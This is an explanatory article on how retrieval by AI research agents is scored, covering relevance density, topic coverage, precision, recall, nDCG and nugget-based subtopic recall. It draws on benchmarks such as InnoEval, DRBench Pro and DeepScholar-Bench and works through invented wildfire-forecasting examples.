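# Measuring the quality of retrieval for AI research agents

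## What is scored when a research agent searches

An AI research agent plans searches, retrieves sources such as scientific papers, web pages or code repositories, and writes an answer or a report from them. Its retrieval pipeline turns a request into a set of sources, which an evaluator can score before anyone reads the report. Scoring search results is much older than research agents. It comes from information retrieval, the branch of computer science concerned with finding documents, and most measures now used for agents descend from those designed for indexes and search engines.

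*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for papers, web pages and code related to a research idea, then grades the idea on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. To compare the system's search engine with those of earlier systems, the researchers scored the retrieved sets on relevance density, topic coverage, diversity and quality.

### From request to citation

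Suppose the request is a research idea for helping towns plan evacuations by forecasting how a wildfire will spread. A neural network would make the forecasts from satellite images and wind data and attach an uncertainty to each one. InnoEval starts by writing a separate group of queries for each part of the idea, such as the motivation and the method, and for each search tool, including Google Scholar, Google Search and GitHub. It then adds synonyms, because research communities often use different words for the same thing. A forestry paper might use "fire behaviour" where a machine learning paper uses "wildfire spread".

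A search usually returns only a title, a URL and a snippet for each result, and the agent must fetch a page in a second step to see its content. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formalises this set-up.

InnoEval reranks and filters its search results before opening any in full. It first compares each result with the idea using an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, and keeps the 30 closest results of each type. A second model rescores those for similarity. A large language model (LLM) also scores the results for relevance and quality, taking account of citations, venue and repository stars, and its score carries 80% of the weight in the final ranking. The system keeps the top ten papers, ten web pages and ten repositories. After reading these, it uses what it found to rewrite its queries, broadening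 those that were too specific and narrowing those that were too broad, and searches again, for up to three rounds.

Last, an agent that writes a report cites some of what it has read.

### Returned, opened or cited

"The retrieved set" can therefore mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in size. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, logged the stages for seven language models that searched the same snapshot of Wikipedia, with the same budget of actions, on 144 research questions. These are the averages per question for three of the models:

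| Model | Searches | Pages returned | Open calls | Citation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 10.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 | 18.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11.6 | 119.5 | 27.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.8 | 55.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

A report may cite one page several times, so the number of distinct pages cited may be lower than the figure in the last column. GLM 5.2 returned about 45 more pages per question than Qwen3.8 Max but opened and cited roughly the same number. Scoring the returned pages could therefore show a large difference between the two models that would nearly disappear if only the cited pages were scored.

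Any score of retrieval quality starts from relevance labels. A person, or an LLM prompted to grade, reads each item and judges how well it fits the request. Some schemes have two labels (relevant or not) and others have several grades. Precision and recall, the two oldest measures in the field, are calculated from these labels. Precision is the share of the items in a set that are relevant. Recall is the share of all existing relevant items that the set contains.

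Now take an agent that returns 74 pages, opens 30 and cites 18 different ones, which is close to the Qwen3.8 Max averages. Suppose that 25 relevant pages exist, and that the agent finds 20 of them but loses a few at each later stage. (The relevance figures are made up.)

| Set scored | Pages | Relevant pages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 74 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Opened | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
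| Cited | 18 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Within a single run, precision triples from the first row to the last while recall falls by a quarter. An evaluator testing the queries and the search engine should probably score the returned set. The opened set is closer to what the agent had available when it wrote. The cited set depends partly on how the writing model cites, so a pipeline that searches badly can still score well on it by citing only the few decent pages it found.

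Outsiders often have little choice about what to score, because commercial systems do not always disclose what they read. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined the logs of about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited around ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. The logs of OpenAI's models showed almost no gap between visits and citations, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI trimming its logs. Differences in "pages visited" between these vendors would therefore partly reflect what each one logs.

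All four of Qiao and colleagues' scores describe R, which they define as "the set of all resources retrieved by a method". In their pipeline, this definition could mean either every raw search result or only the ten of each type that pass the filter.

Evaluators also have to decide whether writing queries counts as retrieval. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) count writing sub-queries as part of generation, because an LLM decides what to ask and when, and because they wanted to measure the search engine alone. For someone choosing between whole agents, it makes more sense to count query writing as retrieval, since a badly worded query misses papers just as a weak search engine does.

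### Rankings and nuggets

Precision and recall do not depend on the order of the results, but nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does. Each item gets credit according to its relevance label, and the credit shrinks further down the list. In the common version, the third item keeps half of its credit and the seventh keeps a third. The evaluator adds up the credit and divides it by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Order matters greatly for a person who gives up after the first few results. An agent can read much further down, but it also works from the top of the list, so the ranking still affects what it opens.

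These measures don't account for the individual facts in each document, so ten papers can all count as relevant even if they report the same finding. Evaluators address this by using nuggets, the individual facts or points that a complete answer should contain. Voorhees's *What Gets Measured Gets Done* gives an example from a question-answering test, in which the assessor listed six nuggets for the question "What is a golden parachute?" Among them were that it is an agreement between a company and its top executives, that it pays executives who lose their jobs, and that it gives executives an incentive to join. One system returned six passages that together contained every nugget except the incentive to join, but two of the passages contributed nothing.

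The same method works for a retrieved set. Someone marks which nuggets each document contains, and the set's subtopic recall is the share of all nuggets that appear in at least one document. In the golden parachute example, subtopic recall would be five sixths, no matter how many of the passages were useless.

### Fixed collections and the open web

Measuring recall requires a list of every relevant document, and the traditional way to get one is the Cranfield method. It is named after the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, where Cyril Cleverdon tested indexing systems in the 1960s. The experimenter fixes a collection of documents, a set of requests, and the relevance labels that link the two. Every system then searches the same documents for the same requests, so a difference in score reflects a difference between the systems. Voorhees's modern examples of the method in *The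 Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* include TREC, the evaluation conference that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992.

Lecture slides from NIST list some strong assumptions behind the method: topical similarity can stand in for relevance, all relevant documents are equally desirable, the relevance of one document does not depend on the others, and the labels are complete, which makes recall knowable. Critics object that recall is unknowable. The independence assumption is also questionable for research agents, because the tenth paper with the same result adds little to a report.

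The labels stopped being complete once collections grew. TREC responded with pooling, which means merging the top results of every participating system, having people label the merged pool, and treating everything outside it as not relevant. For the TREC-8 collection, from about 1999, assessors made 86,830 judgments on 50 topics. The collection held some 525,000 documents, so they looked at about a third of one percent of the possible pairs of topic and document. The labels still held up well in a 2021 check that Voorhees describes, which used five new search runs, three of them based on modern neural networks. Assessors labelled another 3,842 documents and found 158 new relevant ones, but the ranking of the systems barely changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.99, where 1 means the same order).

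Pooling has a limit, though, and TREC reached it that same year with a collection 3.7 times as large as its predecessor. For 40 of its 57 topics, more than half of the documents that assessors labelled were relevant, a sign that many more relevant documents lay outside the pool. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) report in *Too many Relevants* that the labelling budget ran out before the assessors had an adequate sample of the relevant documents. They conclude that measures based on recall were unreliable on that collection, even for the systems whose results had contributed to the pool.

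The open web is far larger than any of these collections, and nobody has a list of what is in it. Precision can still be measured there. If a pipeline returns 20 papers on wildfire forecasting, someone can read and label all 20. But recall cannot, because its denominator includes the relevant papers that no pipeline found. nDCG has a milder version of this problem, since the best possible ordering depends on which relevant items exist.

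This partly explains the form of the four InnoEval scores, all of which an evaluator can calculate from the request and the retrieved set alone. As a result, a missed paper doesn't affect any of the scores unless its absence shows up as a missing topic.

A relevance label for a live web page applies to the page as it was on the day it was judged, and the page may since have changed. *EverydayBench* (2026) had the same judge check a fixed set of agent outputs on 77 tasks against the live web at different times. The mean score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, review counts and availability had changed. *LongSearchEval* (2026) warns that cited pages may also redirect, disappear or become blocked by the time someone rechecks them.

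One response is to go back to a fixed collection. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard factual questions, uses one of about 100,000 documents. For research ideas, the closest match is *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a collection built with 184 researchers. They looked back at 207 of their own projects and said which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with the question as it stood at the start. A system has to find those papers among 191,000 others, and the best system placed 48% of them in its top 20. But the researchers labelled only about 13 papers per question, and a useful paper they weren't shown counts as irrelevant, much as it would have at TREC.

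Such collections are also scarce. Papers are easy to gather in bulk, but *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) points out that they become a test collection only when someone adds queries and relevance assessments, which few people have done for academic search.

### Why score retrieval apart from the report

Scoring the search is difficult, but grading only the finished report has its own problems. It is slow, because every change to the search engine would require a fresh run of the whole agent, and Qiao and colleagues put the full evaluation of a single idea at about half an hour. Samuel and colleagues add that each new report needs new judgments, while a label on a document can be reused for every later system that finds it. They also note that the writing model adds noise, since different LLMs can produce divergent texts from identical sources.

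The other reason to score retrieval separately is to find out where a model falls short. On 24 of their questions, Huang and colleagues applied the same measure of breadth (how many of the main directions of a subject the material covers, and how fully) to what each model retrieved and then to its report. Qwen3.7 Plus scored higher than Qwen3.8 Max on retrieved material, 52.9 to 49.4, but lower on the report, 33.8 to 44.4. Someone who saw only the reports might well have tried to improve Qwen3.7 Plus's search, although most of the loss came after retrieval. Across all seven models, 47% of the points that the retrieved material covered fully were no longer fully covered in the reports.

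### Four pipelines to compare

An invented example shows how the scores behave. The request is the wildfire idea, with eight topic words: wildfire, spread, forecasting, satellite, wind, neural network, uncertainty and evacuation. Exactly 20 highly relevant papers exist, though nobody would know this number in practice. Four pipelines search for these papers, and each pipeline's score covers everything it returns.

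| Pipeline | Papers returned | Highly relevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 4 |
| Broad | 20 | 10 |
| Padded | 40 | 10 |
| Single | 1 | 1 |

Padded returns the same 20 papers as Broad plus 20 that are entirely off topic, so a reader has twice as many to get through. Single returns only one paper, which is highly relevant.

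## Relevance density: the share of retrieved items that are highly relevant

Relevance density is the simplest of the four InnoEval scores. If R is the set of resources that a pipeline retrieved, and R_h is the part of it that counts as highly relevant, then

relevance density = |R_h| / |R|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". An LLM grader reads each resource alongside the research idea and judges how well they fit. Resources that reach the threshold for "highly relevant" go into R_h, and the evaluator divides their number by the size of the whole set. Qiao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the grader. They divide by the size of the set so that a method can't win simply by retrieving more.

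In other words, relevance density is precision with a strict threshold. These are the results for the four invented pipelines:

| Pipeline | Highly relevant papers | Papers returned | Relevance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Narrow | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Broad | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Padded | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

Padded's 20 off-topic papers make its density half that of Broad. Single comes first with one paper, since the score favours very small sets.

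Density can help show which part of a search engine makes its results relevant. *SciAtlas* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same team, describes a graph that links 43 million papers through citations, authors and shared concepts. A search starts from the closest matches and spreads outwards along the links. When the researchers switched off the spreading, density fell the most. Removing the keywords from the graph mainly hurt topic coverage, diversity and quality. The researchers concluded that the links help separate papers that bear on an idea from those that merely resemble it.

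### Where to draw the line

Neither of these papers gives the threshold for "highly relevant". The closest is the scale from 0 to 10 that InnoEval's search agent uses to rank its results, where a paper that shares some of the idea's methodology or problem domain gets 5 or 6, and a "highly relevant" paper gets 7 or 8. A paper that uses a neural network to forecast floods from satellite images shares most of the wildfire idea's method but not its subject, so one grader might give it a 6 and another a 7. With a threshold of 7, it would count as highly relevant only under the second grader's score.

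The scale's criteria also vary by type of resource. A code repository needs meaningful code and some documentation to earn a 7, so a repository on exactly the right subject could score lower because it has no documentation.

A lenient threshold can make a score useless for comparison. *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (2026) ran a small test with three queries and 100 papers, graded from "not relevant" to "highly relevant", and counted even marginally relevant papers as relevant. The top five results for every query passed, so precision was a perfect 1.0 and a better search engine could not have raised it. On the same results, nDCG, which takes account of the grades and the order, averaged only 0.75, which left room for improvement.

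The threshold also affects how far apart two systems appear. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a scientific search product, domain experts graded the top five results for 115 questions from 0 to 4 without knowing which system had produced them. Counting grades of 2 or more as relevant, Redpine's precision was 75.2%, against 39.8% for a PubMed search tool, a gap of 35 percentage points. The mean grades were 2.43 and 1.38, or 61% and 35% of the maximum, a gap of 26 points. Redpine scored higher on both measures, but a seller would have reason to report precision because it gives the larger gap.

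Even with a fixed scale, someone has to decide what earns the top grade. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) tests agents that search for datasets, and its grading scheme, by design, gives full marks to a very specific dataset if the query was broad. For example, data on fires in one Californian county would be highly relevant to a query for "wildfire data", but only partially relevant to a query for wildfire data covering all of California. This seems reasonable for someone exploring a subject, but less so for someone who wanted national data and forgot to say so.

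### Averaging grades instead

Evaluators can avoid a single threshold by averaging the grades. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark for systems that search for research and write it up. The June 2025 set has 63 queries, each built from a recent computer science paper accepted at a conference. The system receives the paper's abstract and has to write the related-work section, which discusses earlier research. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers limited web search to arXiv, the preprint server, and removed anything published after the paper.

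The set that they score, S, consists of the arXiv links in the finished report, so it is a cited set. An LLM judge gives each source s a grade, Rel(s), of 0, 1 or 2. The relevance rate is

RR(S) = (sum of Rel(s) over all sources in S) / 2|S|

and it equals 1 when every source gets the top grade.

Suppose that six of Broad's ten weaker papers are partly relevant and the other four are irrelevant. Its relevance rate is then (10 × 2 + 6 × 1) / (2 × 20) = 0.65. This is the average of its strict precision, which counts only highly relevant papers (0.50), and its lenient precision, which also counts partly relevant ones (0.80). The same is true of any set graded from 0 to 2, because a source graded 2 counts toward both precisions and a source graded 1 counts only toward the lenient one.

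However, averaging loses some information. A set made up entirely of partly relevant papers has a relevance rate of 0.50, and so does a set that is half highly relevant and half irrelevant. A writer would probably prefer the second set if the irrelevant papers are easy to spot. The relevance rate also doesn't determine the density. A rate of 0.629, for example, is compatible with any density from 0.258 (if all the other papers are partly relevant) to 0.629 (if they are all irrelevant).

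The paper's formula uses grades from 0 to 2, but the printed judge prompt allows only 0 or 1. With those grades, the relevance rate could not exceed 0.5. Many of the published results are higher, so they must have been produced with a different prompt or formula.

### When experts score below a machine

These are some of the relevance rates for the June 2025 set:

| Source of the references | Relevance rate |
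|---|---|
| DeepScholar-ref with o3 | .645 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | .629 |
| Search agent with o3 | .610 |
| Human-written reference lists | .585 |
| STORM with Llama 4 | .218 |

DeepScholar-ref is the researchers' own open-source pipeline, o3 is an OpenAI model, and STORM is an older system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Three of the automated systems in the table scored higher than the people who wrote the papers.

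This doesn't show that the machines chose better references. The judge sees a candidate source's title and abstract together with the human-written related-work section, and decides whether the source is relevant to that section. The experts' references are the works that the section discusses, so nearly all of them should count as relevant, but they earned only 58.5% of the available marks. The most likely explanation is that the judge was mostly checking how closely an abstract matched the paper's main subject. The wildfire paper might need to cite a general method for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, but the abstract for that method wouldn't mention fire.

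Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. Patel and colleagues used an LLM to pick out the important references in each human list, meaning those that a good related-work section must include. When they gave DeepScholar-ref these references in place of search results, the sets scored between .68 and .69. Even a system that found exactly the important references would therefore score below .7, so .629 seems much closer to the practical maximum than it first appears.

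The experts also cite more widely, averaging 23 references per list against 17 for OpenAI DeepResearch. Many of their lists contain a large number of non-essential references, which may give broader context or help the narrative. These probably account for much of the drop from about .69 to .585. OpenAI's system kept closer to the subject but cited less than a fifth of the important references.

The difference between people and a machine here is only four points (.585 to .629), and I would not read much into it. On a second set of 200 queries, from November 2025, which extended the benchmark to fields such as physics and economics, DeepScholar-ref with o3 scored .568 and the search agent with o3 scored .623. In June, their order was the opposite. The judge also agrees with human graders only about 70% of the time.

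### Raising the score without better searching

Several choices can change the density of a set even though the search engine has found nothing new. Here is what they could do to Broad:

| Change | Highly relevant / total | Relevance density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 20 | 0.50 |
| Require a paper to deal with evacuation as well | 3 / 20 | 0.15 |
| Count the preprints of five good papers separately | 15 / 25 | 0.60 |
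| Count passages instead of papers | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |
| Filter out doubtful papers | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |

The stricter threshold in the second row assumes that only three of the ten papers discuss evacuation. Near-duplicates, such as a preprint and its journal version, can raise the density instead. If the evaluator doesn't merge them before counting, a pipeline that leaves duplicates of highly relevant papers in its results will score higher than one that removes them.

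The fourth row assumes that the pipeline splits documents into chunks and returns three relevant passages from each good paper and one irrelevant passage from each of the others. Splitting can also lower relevance density, since a long and useful paper contains many irrelevant passages. One remedy is to score the chunks but calculate the share over documents. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) gives each document the score of its best chunk, so irrelevant text elsewhere in the document doesn't lower its score. But a very long document has more chances to produce one good chunk.

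The same paper then averages only the five best documents, on the grounds that research agents often retrieve a lot of noise and an average over everything would hide their ability to find important material. Broad and Padded would score the same on this measure because their five best papers are the same. The measure is useful for judging the best material an agent can find, but less useful to someone who has to pay for the agent to read another 20 irrelevant papers.

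A final filter is harder to judge, because filtering is a legitimate part of retrieval. In the last row, the filter removes eight of Broad's ten weaker papers and, by mistake, two of the good ones. An agent that can read only ten papers may well be better off with this filter. But Broad now returns fewer good papers, and its density has risen to match Narrow's.

Filters of this kind are common. DeepScholar-ref has an LLM check whether each abstract is relevant to the query, discards those that fail, and keeps at most 30 of the rest. On average, its relevance rate was only 6% higher than that of search agents with the same main models, so a filter doesn't guarantee a large gain. (The two kinds of system also differ in other ways.)

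In InnoEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplies most of the ranking score that decides which ten papers, web pages and repositories survive the filter, and it also labels the resources for relevance density. If R means the resources that survive, a high density would partly reflect the consistency of the model's own judgments. Reporting the density before and after the filter, with a separate grader for the labels, would show how much of the score came from the search.

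### Missed papers and repetition

Missed papers don't affect relevance density, so Narrow scores 0.80 despite missing 16 of the 20 highly relevant papers, while Broad, which missed only 10, scores 0.50.

Another comparison in *DeepScholar-Bench* shows the same weakness in the relevance rate. DeepScholar-ref had a relevance rate of .675 when it used parallel.ai, a search service, as its source of papers, and .686 when the researchers gave it the experts' important arXiv references instead. The two rates are almost equal, even though the parallel.ai results contained only 16% of the important references and the second set contained all of them.

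Testing the search engine against a fixed list as well can expose such a difference. The SciAtlas paper does this with TaxoBench, which has 72 expert-written survey taxonomies and 3,815 associated papers. Only the papers that the experts cited count as relevant. SciAtlas scored 32.8 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The best rival scored 21.8.

Repetition doesn't affect the score either. Broad's density would be 0.50 whether its ten good papers all tested similar neural networks on the same few Californian fires or covered topics ranging from satellite data to the timing of evacuations.

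## Topic coverage: how much of the subject the retrieved set reaches

Topic coverage measures how much of the request's subject appears anywhere in the retrieved set. The evaluator, or an LLM, lists the main topic words in the research idea and in each resource. If T is the set of topic words in the idea, and T₁ to Tₙ are the sets of topic words in the n resources, then

topic coverage = |T ∩ (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ)| / |T|

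The union (∪) pools the words from all the resources, and the intersection (∩) keeps those that also occur in the idea. A word counts once, no matter how many resources contain it.

The wildfire request has eight topic words, and the four pipelines reach these shares of them:

| Pipeline | Topic words found | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | all except uncertainty | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Padded | all except uncertainty | 7/8 = 0.875 |
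| Narrow | wildfire, spread, forecasting, neural network | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Single | wildfire, spread | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Apart from the tie, this ranking is the reverse of the ranking by relevance density. Broad scores higher than Narrow because it also includes papers on satellite data, wind and evacuation. Padded's 20 off-topic papers do not lower its score.

A retrieved set can be diverse and still score badly on topic coverage. Qiao and colleagues compared search engines and found that AutoSurvey, a system for writing literature surveys, returned diverse material but neglected the topics of the ideas themselves.

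### Where word matching goes wrong

The formula has no step for synonyms, even though InnoEval's search engine adds them to its queries. Suppose the three evacuation papers in Broad all use "egress" instead of "evacuation". Unless the model that extracts the topic words happens to translate the term, Broad's coverage falls from 7/8 to 6/8, although the papers cover the same subject. This problem probably affects pipelines that search well across research communities the most, because they retrieve more papers with unfamiliar vocabulary.

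A single survey article whose abstract contains all eight topic words scores 1.0, higher than Broad's 20 papers, even if the article has only one sentence on evacuation.

Irrelevant resources can also raise the score, because the formula takes words from every resource in the set. If one of Padded's off-topic papers dealt with uncertainty in medical scans, Padded would score 8/8 and rank above Broad. Taking words only from the highly relevant resources would prevent this, but topic coverage would then also depend on the relevance threshold.

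The most serious gap is in subjects that the request leaves out. Dry vegetation and steep slopes make a wildfire spread faster, but neither is among the eight topic words, so a pipeline gets no credit for finding excellent papers on them. People often ask for research because they don't know a field well, so their requests are likely to omit things that matter.

### Counting facts instead of words

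Nuggets avoid most of these problems, because the list comes from what a complete answer should contain. If N is the list of nuggets for a request, and N(d) is the part of it that document d contains, then for a set of k documents

subtopic recall = |N(d₁) ∪ N(d₂) ∪ … ∪ N(dₖ)| / |N|

This is the formula for topic coverage with facts in place of words. A survey that merely mentions evacuation would earn nothing for it, and a paper on "egress" would count if it contained the right fact. Evaluators usually apply the formula to the top 10 or 20 results and average over many requests. (α-nDCG, which gives less credit for repeated nuggets, uses the same labels.)

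The list is hard to make. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and kept only those with an accepted answer. GPT-4o broke each question and answer into about three nuggets, then marked which nuggets each piece of documentation or code from GitHub supported. A machine learning researcher checked the nuggets for 60 questions and found that about 10% of the nuggets were minor or redundant, but very few key ideas were missing.

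The researchers also dropped every question with a nugget that none of the judged documents supported, which left 672 questions whose nuggets could all be found. On questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, a traditional keyword search reached 48% of the nuggets in its top 20 results. The best pipeline, which combined four search methods and a reranker, reached 73%. When the researchers used the nuggets themselves as the search query, which a real system could not do, coverage rose to 88%. Better queries could therefore recover much of what the best pipeline missed.

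Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *CoverageBench*, avoided starting from scratch by adapting seven existing collections, with 334 requests in total. The nuggets vary a great deal from one collection to another:

- For a collection of news reports, people wrote them as questions with answers.
- For a collection of conversations, each follow-up question became a subtopic.
- For a collection about fairness, the nuggets are attributes such as world regions and levels of popularity. A request for an overview of architecture has to bring back documents about South America, Southern Africa and so on, including both famous and little-known subjects.

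The conversations average about six nuggets per request, and the fairness collection averages about 30. A subtopic recall of 0.6 therefore means something different in each, and only systems tested on the same list of nuggets can be compared directly.

The results show that a search engine can improve on relevance while covering less of the subject. On one of the news collections, adding a reranker left nDCG almost unchanged (0.819 before, 0.821 after), but subtopic recall in the top 20 fell from 0.836 to 0.786. Samuel and colleagues think the reranker ranked documents on particular aspects of each request higher and pushed documents on other aspects out of the top 20. On the conversations, nDCG ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 across six search set-ups, while subtopic recall stayed between 0.58 and 0.64. The set-up with the highest subtopic recall ranked fourth of the six on nDCG.

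### Key references and complete evidence

For academic work, an evaluator can list papers instead of facts. *DeepScholar-Bench* uses the important references from each human-written list, leaving out any that the writer could have omitted or replaced with another source. If E is the set of important references and S is the set that a system cites, then

reference coverage = |S ∩ E| / |E|

OpenAI DeepResearch scored 0.187, and every other system that Patel and colleagues tested also stayed well below 0.4.

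Reference coverage is stricter than subtopic recall because substitutes don't count. If two groups have shown that a change of wind explains most forecasting errors, either paper matches that item on a nugget list, but a reference list may contain only one of them. Excluding replaceable references reduces this problem, but only if the labeler knows the alternatives.

The same choice arises when a question needs several pieces of evidence. *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes two scores. All@K, the stricter one, counts a search as successful only if every required page is among the top K results. Hit@K per hop requires at least one acceptable page for each step of the reasoning, so it allows alternative pages. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) chooses the settings of search systems using a version of All@K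 called Perfect Recall, which is the share of queries for which the final set contains all the required passages.

An all-or-nothing score makes sense when one missing fact prevents a correct answer. For example, finding the birthplace of a film's director requires both who directed the film and where that person was born. But for a literature review with 20 important references, nearly every retrieved set would score zero, whether it missed one reference or 19.

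In *AstroGenesis*, Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent for astrophysics partly on questions that may require several papers. For 79.2% of these questions, at least one relevant paper appeared in the top five results. This result is a useful check that the search works at all, but it doesn't show how often the agent found everything a question required.

### Breadth and depth on a tree of knowledge

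DRBench Pro arranges facts in a tree, unlike a flat list of nuggets, which treats every fact as equally important and unrelated to the others. Huang and colleagues built the trees by starting from 48 Wikipedia articles, such as those on the Cray-1 supercomputer and the temperance movement, and following links up to three steps out. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each research question to fit ten branches it had picked from a tree, and wrote one criterion for every link. A report meets a criterion if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

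An average question has about 306 criteria, and 80% of them concern the third step. A flat count would mostly measure fine detail, so the researchers combine the judgments from the tips of the tree towards the root. A link at a tip scores 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not. For any other link, let x be 1 or 0 in the same way:

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the links below)

depth = 0.25x + 0.75 × (weighted depth of the links below) × c

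Here c is 1 if the report covers the link and 0.75 if it does not, so a gap reduces the credit for everything beyond it. Weighted depth gives each chain half the weight of the next better one, so the best-developed chain counts most. The ten branches count equally for breadth, but the best ones again count more for depth. Overall coverage is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on the other.

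Take a branch of the wildfire subject with a single chain of three links: wind drives the fire, wind carries embers, and embers start new fires ahead of the front. Three reports each cover two of the links:

| Links covered | Flat coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| First and third | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Second and third | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

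The weights are a matter of judgment, but the results seem closer to what readers value. Three experts rated 72 reports, and for each question Huang and colleagues compared the order of the ratings with that of the scores. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.75 for overall coverage and 0.51 for the flat share of criteria.

These are the results in percent for all 16 agents. "Snapshot" means the agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the web.

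| Agent | Search | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Web | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 |
| Grok 4.5 | Web | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 |
| o3 Deep Research | Web | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Snapshot | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Web | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Web | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Web | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 |
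| MiniMax M3 | Snapshot | 45.34 | 44.34 | 47.55 |
| GLM 5.2 | Snapshot | 45.34 | 44.61 | 47.09 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Web | 44.76 | 40.86 | 50.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Snapshot | 42.63 | 41.42 | 45.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Snapshot | 39.22 | 36.96 | 43.03 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Web | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Snapshot | 36.10 | 35.37 | 37.94 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Web | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 |
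| Gemma 4 31B | Snapshot | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 |

Perplexity Sonar Deep Research ranks third on depth but eleventh on breadth, a difference the overall score doesn't show. Qwen3.8 Max gained more than 15 points of breadth when it searched the Wikipedia snapshot within the researchers' own framework. One possible reason is that the criteria also came from Wikipedia, so an agent confined to Wikipedia was searching a source that covered them.

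The table covers finished reports. Huang and colleagues also scored the material that the seven snapshot agents retrieved. GLM 5.2 did best, with a breadth of 55.0% and a depth of 57.8%, so all seven agents were missing a good deal before they began to write.

### Why each addition tends to add less

Topic coverage and subtopic recall are monotone, meaning that adding a document can never lower them. Their denominators are fixed, and the union of what the retrieved documents cover cannot shrink. Adding a document can, however, lower relevance density.

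Subtopic recall also has diminishing returns. Suppose that a complete answer to the wildfire request needs six nuggets, numbered 1 to 6, and that three papers contain them:

| Paper | Nuggets | New nuggets if chosen first | New nuggets after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1 |

B and C would each contribute three nuggets to an empty set, but only one to a set that already has A. In general, if a set S is part of a larger set L, and d is a document outside both, then

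f(S ∪ {d}) − f(S) ≥ f(L ∪ {d}) − f(L)

where f is the score. The reason is simple: any nugget that is new to the larger set is also new to the smaller one. A score with this property is submodular.

Submodularity matters for choosing documents. Finding the best k documents out of thousands can require checking an enormous number of combinations. The greedy method is much quicker. It takes the document with the most nuggets, then repeatedly adds the one with the most new nuggets. With room for two papers, it takes A and then either B or C, which covers five nuggets, while the best choice, B and C, covers all six.

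The greedy method can therefore miss the best set, but it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best set's score. At each step, adding all k documents in the best set would close the remaining gap to that score, so at least one of them would close 1/k of the gap or more. The greedy method picks a document that does at least as well. Each step thus leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap, and after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score. For two documents this is a quarter, which guarantees at least 75% of the best score, and the example achieves 5/6, or 83%.

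The greedy method requires knowing which nuggets each document contains. An evaluator with a labelled collection can use it to estimate the most that 20 documents could cover. If that maximum is 0.65, a subtopic recall of 0.6 is a good result. A live pipeline doesn't have these labels, so it can only estimate what each document will add.

The guarantee doesn't extend to every score in this family. If a question needs two pages, finding the first adds nothing to All@K and finding the second raises it from 0 to 1, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Depth in DRBench Pro can behave the same way. In the chain about embers, the third link adds 0.32 to the depth of an empty report, but 0.56 to a report that already covers the first two. Greedy selection could do badly on such scores because it may pass over a document that adds value only once another document is in the set.

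### Scoring the set as a whole

Even a complete set can be hard to use if its documents contradict each other or bury the facts in filler. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SetwiseEvalKit, a benchmark that scores sets of documents on nine qualities. Of these, completeness is the closest to subtopic recall. Complementarity measures whether the documents together supply more than any one of them does, and reachability measures whether a model with no other knowledge could work out the answer from the set.

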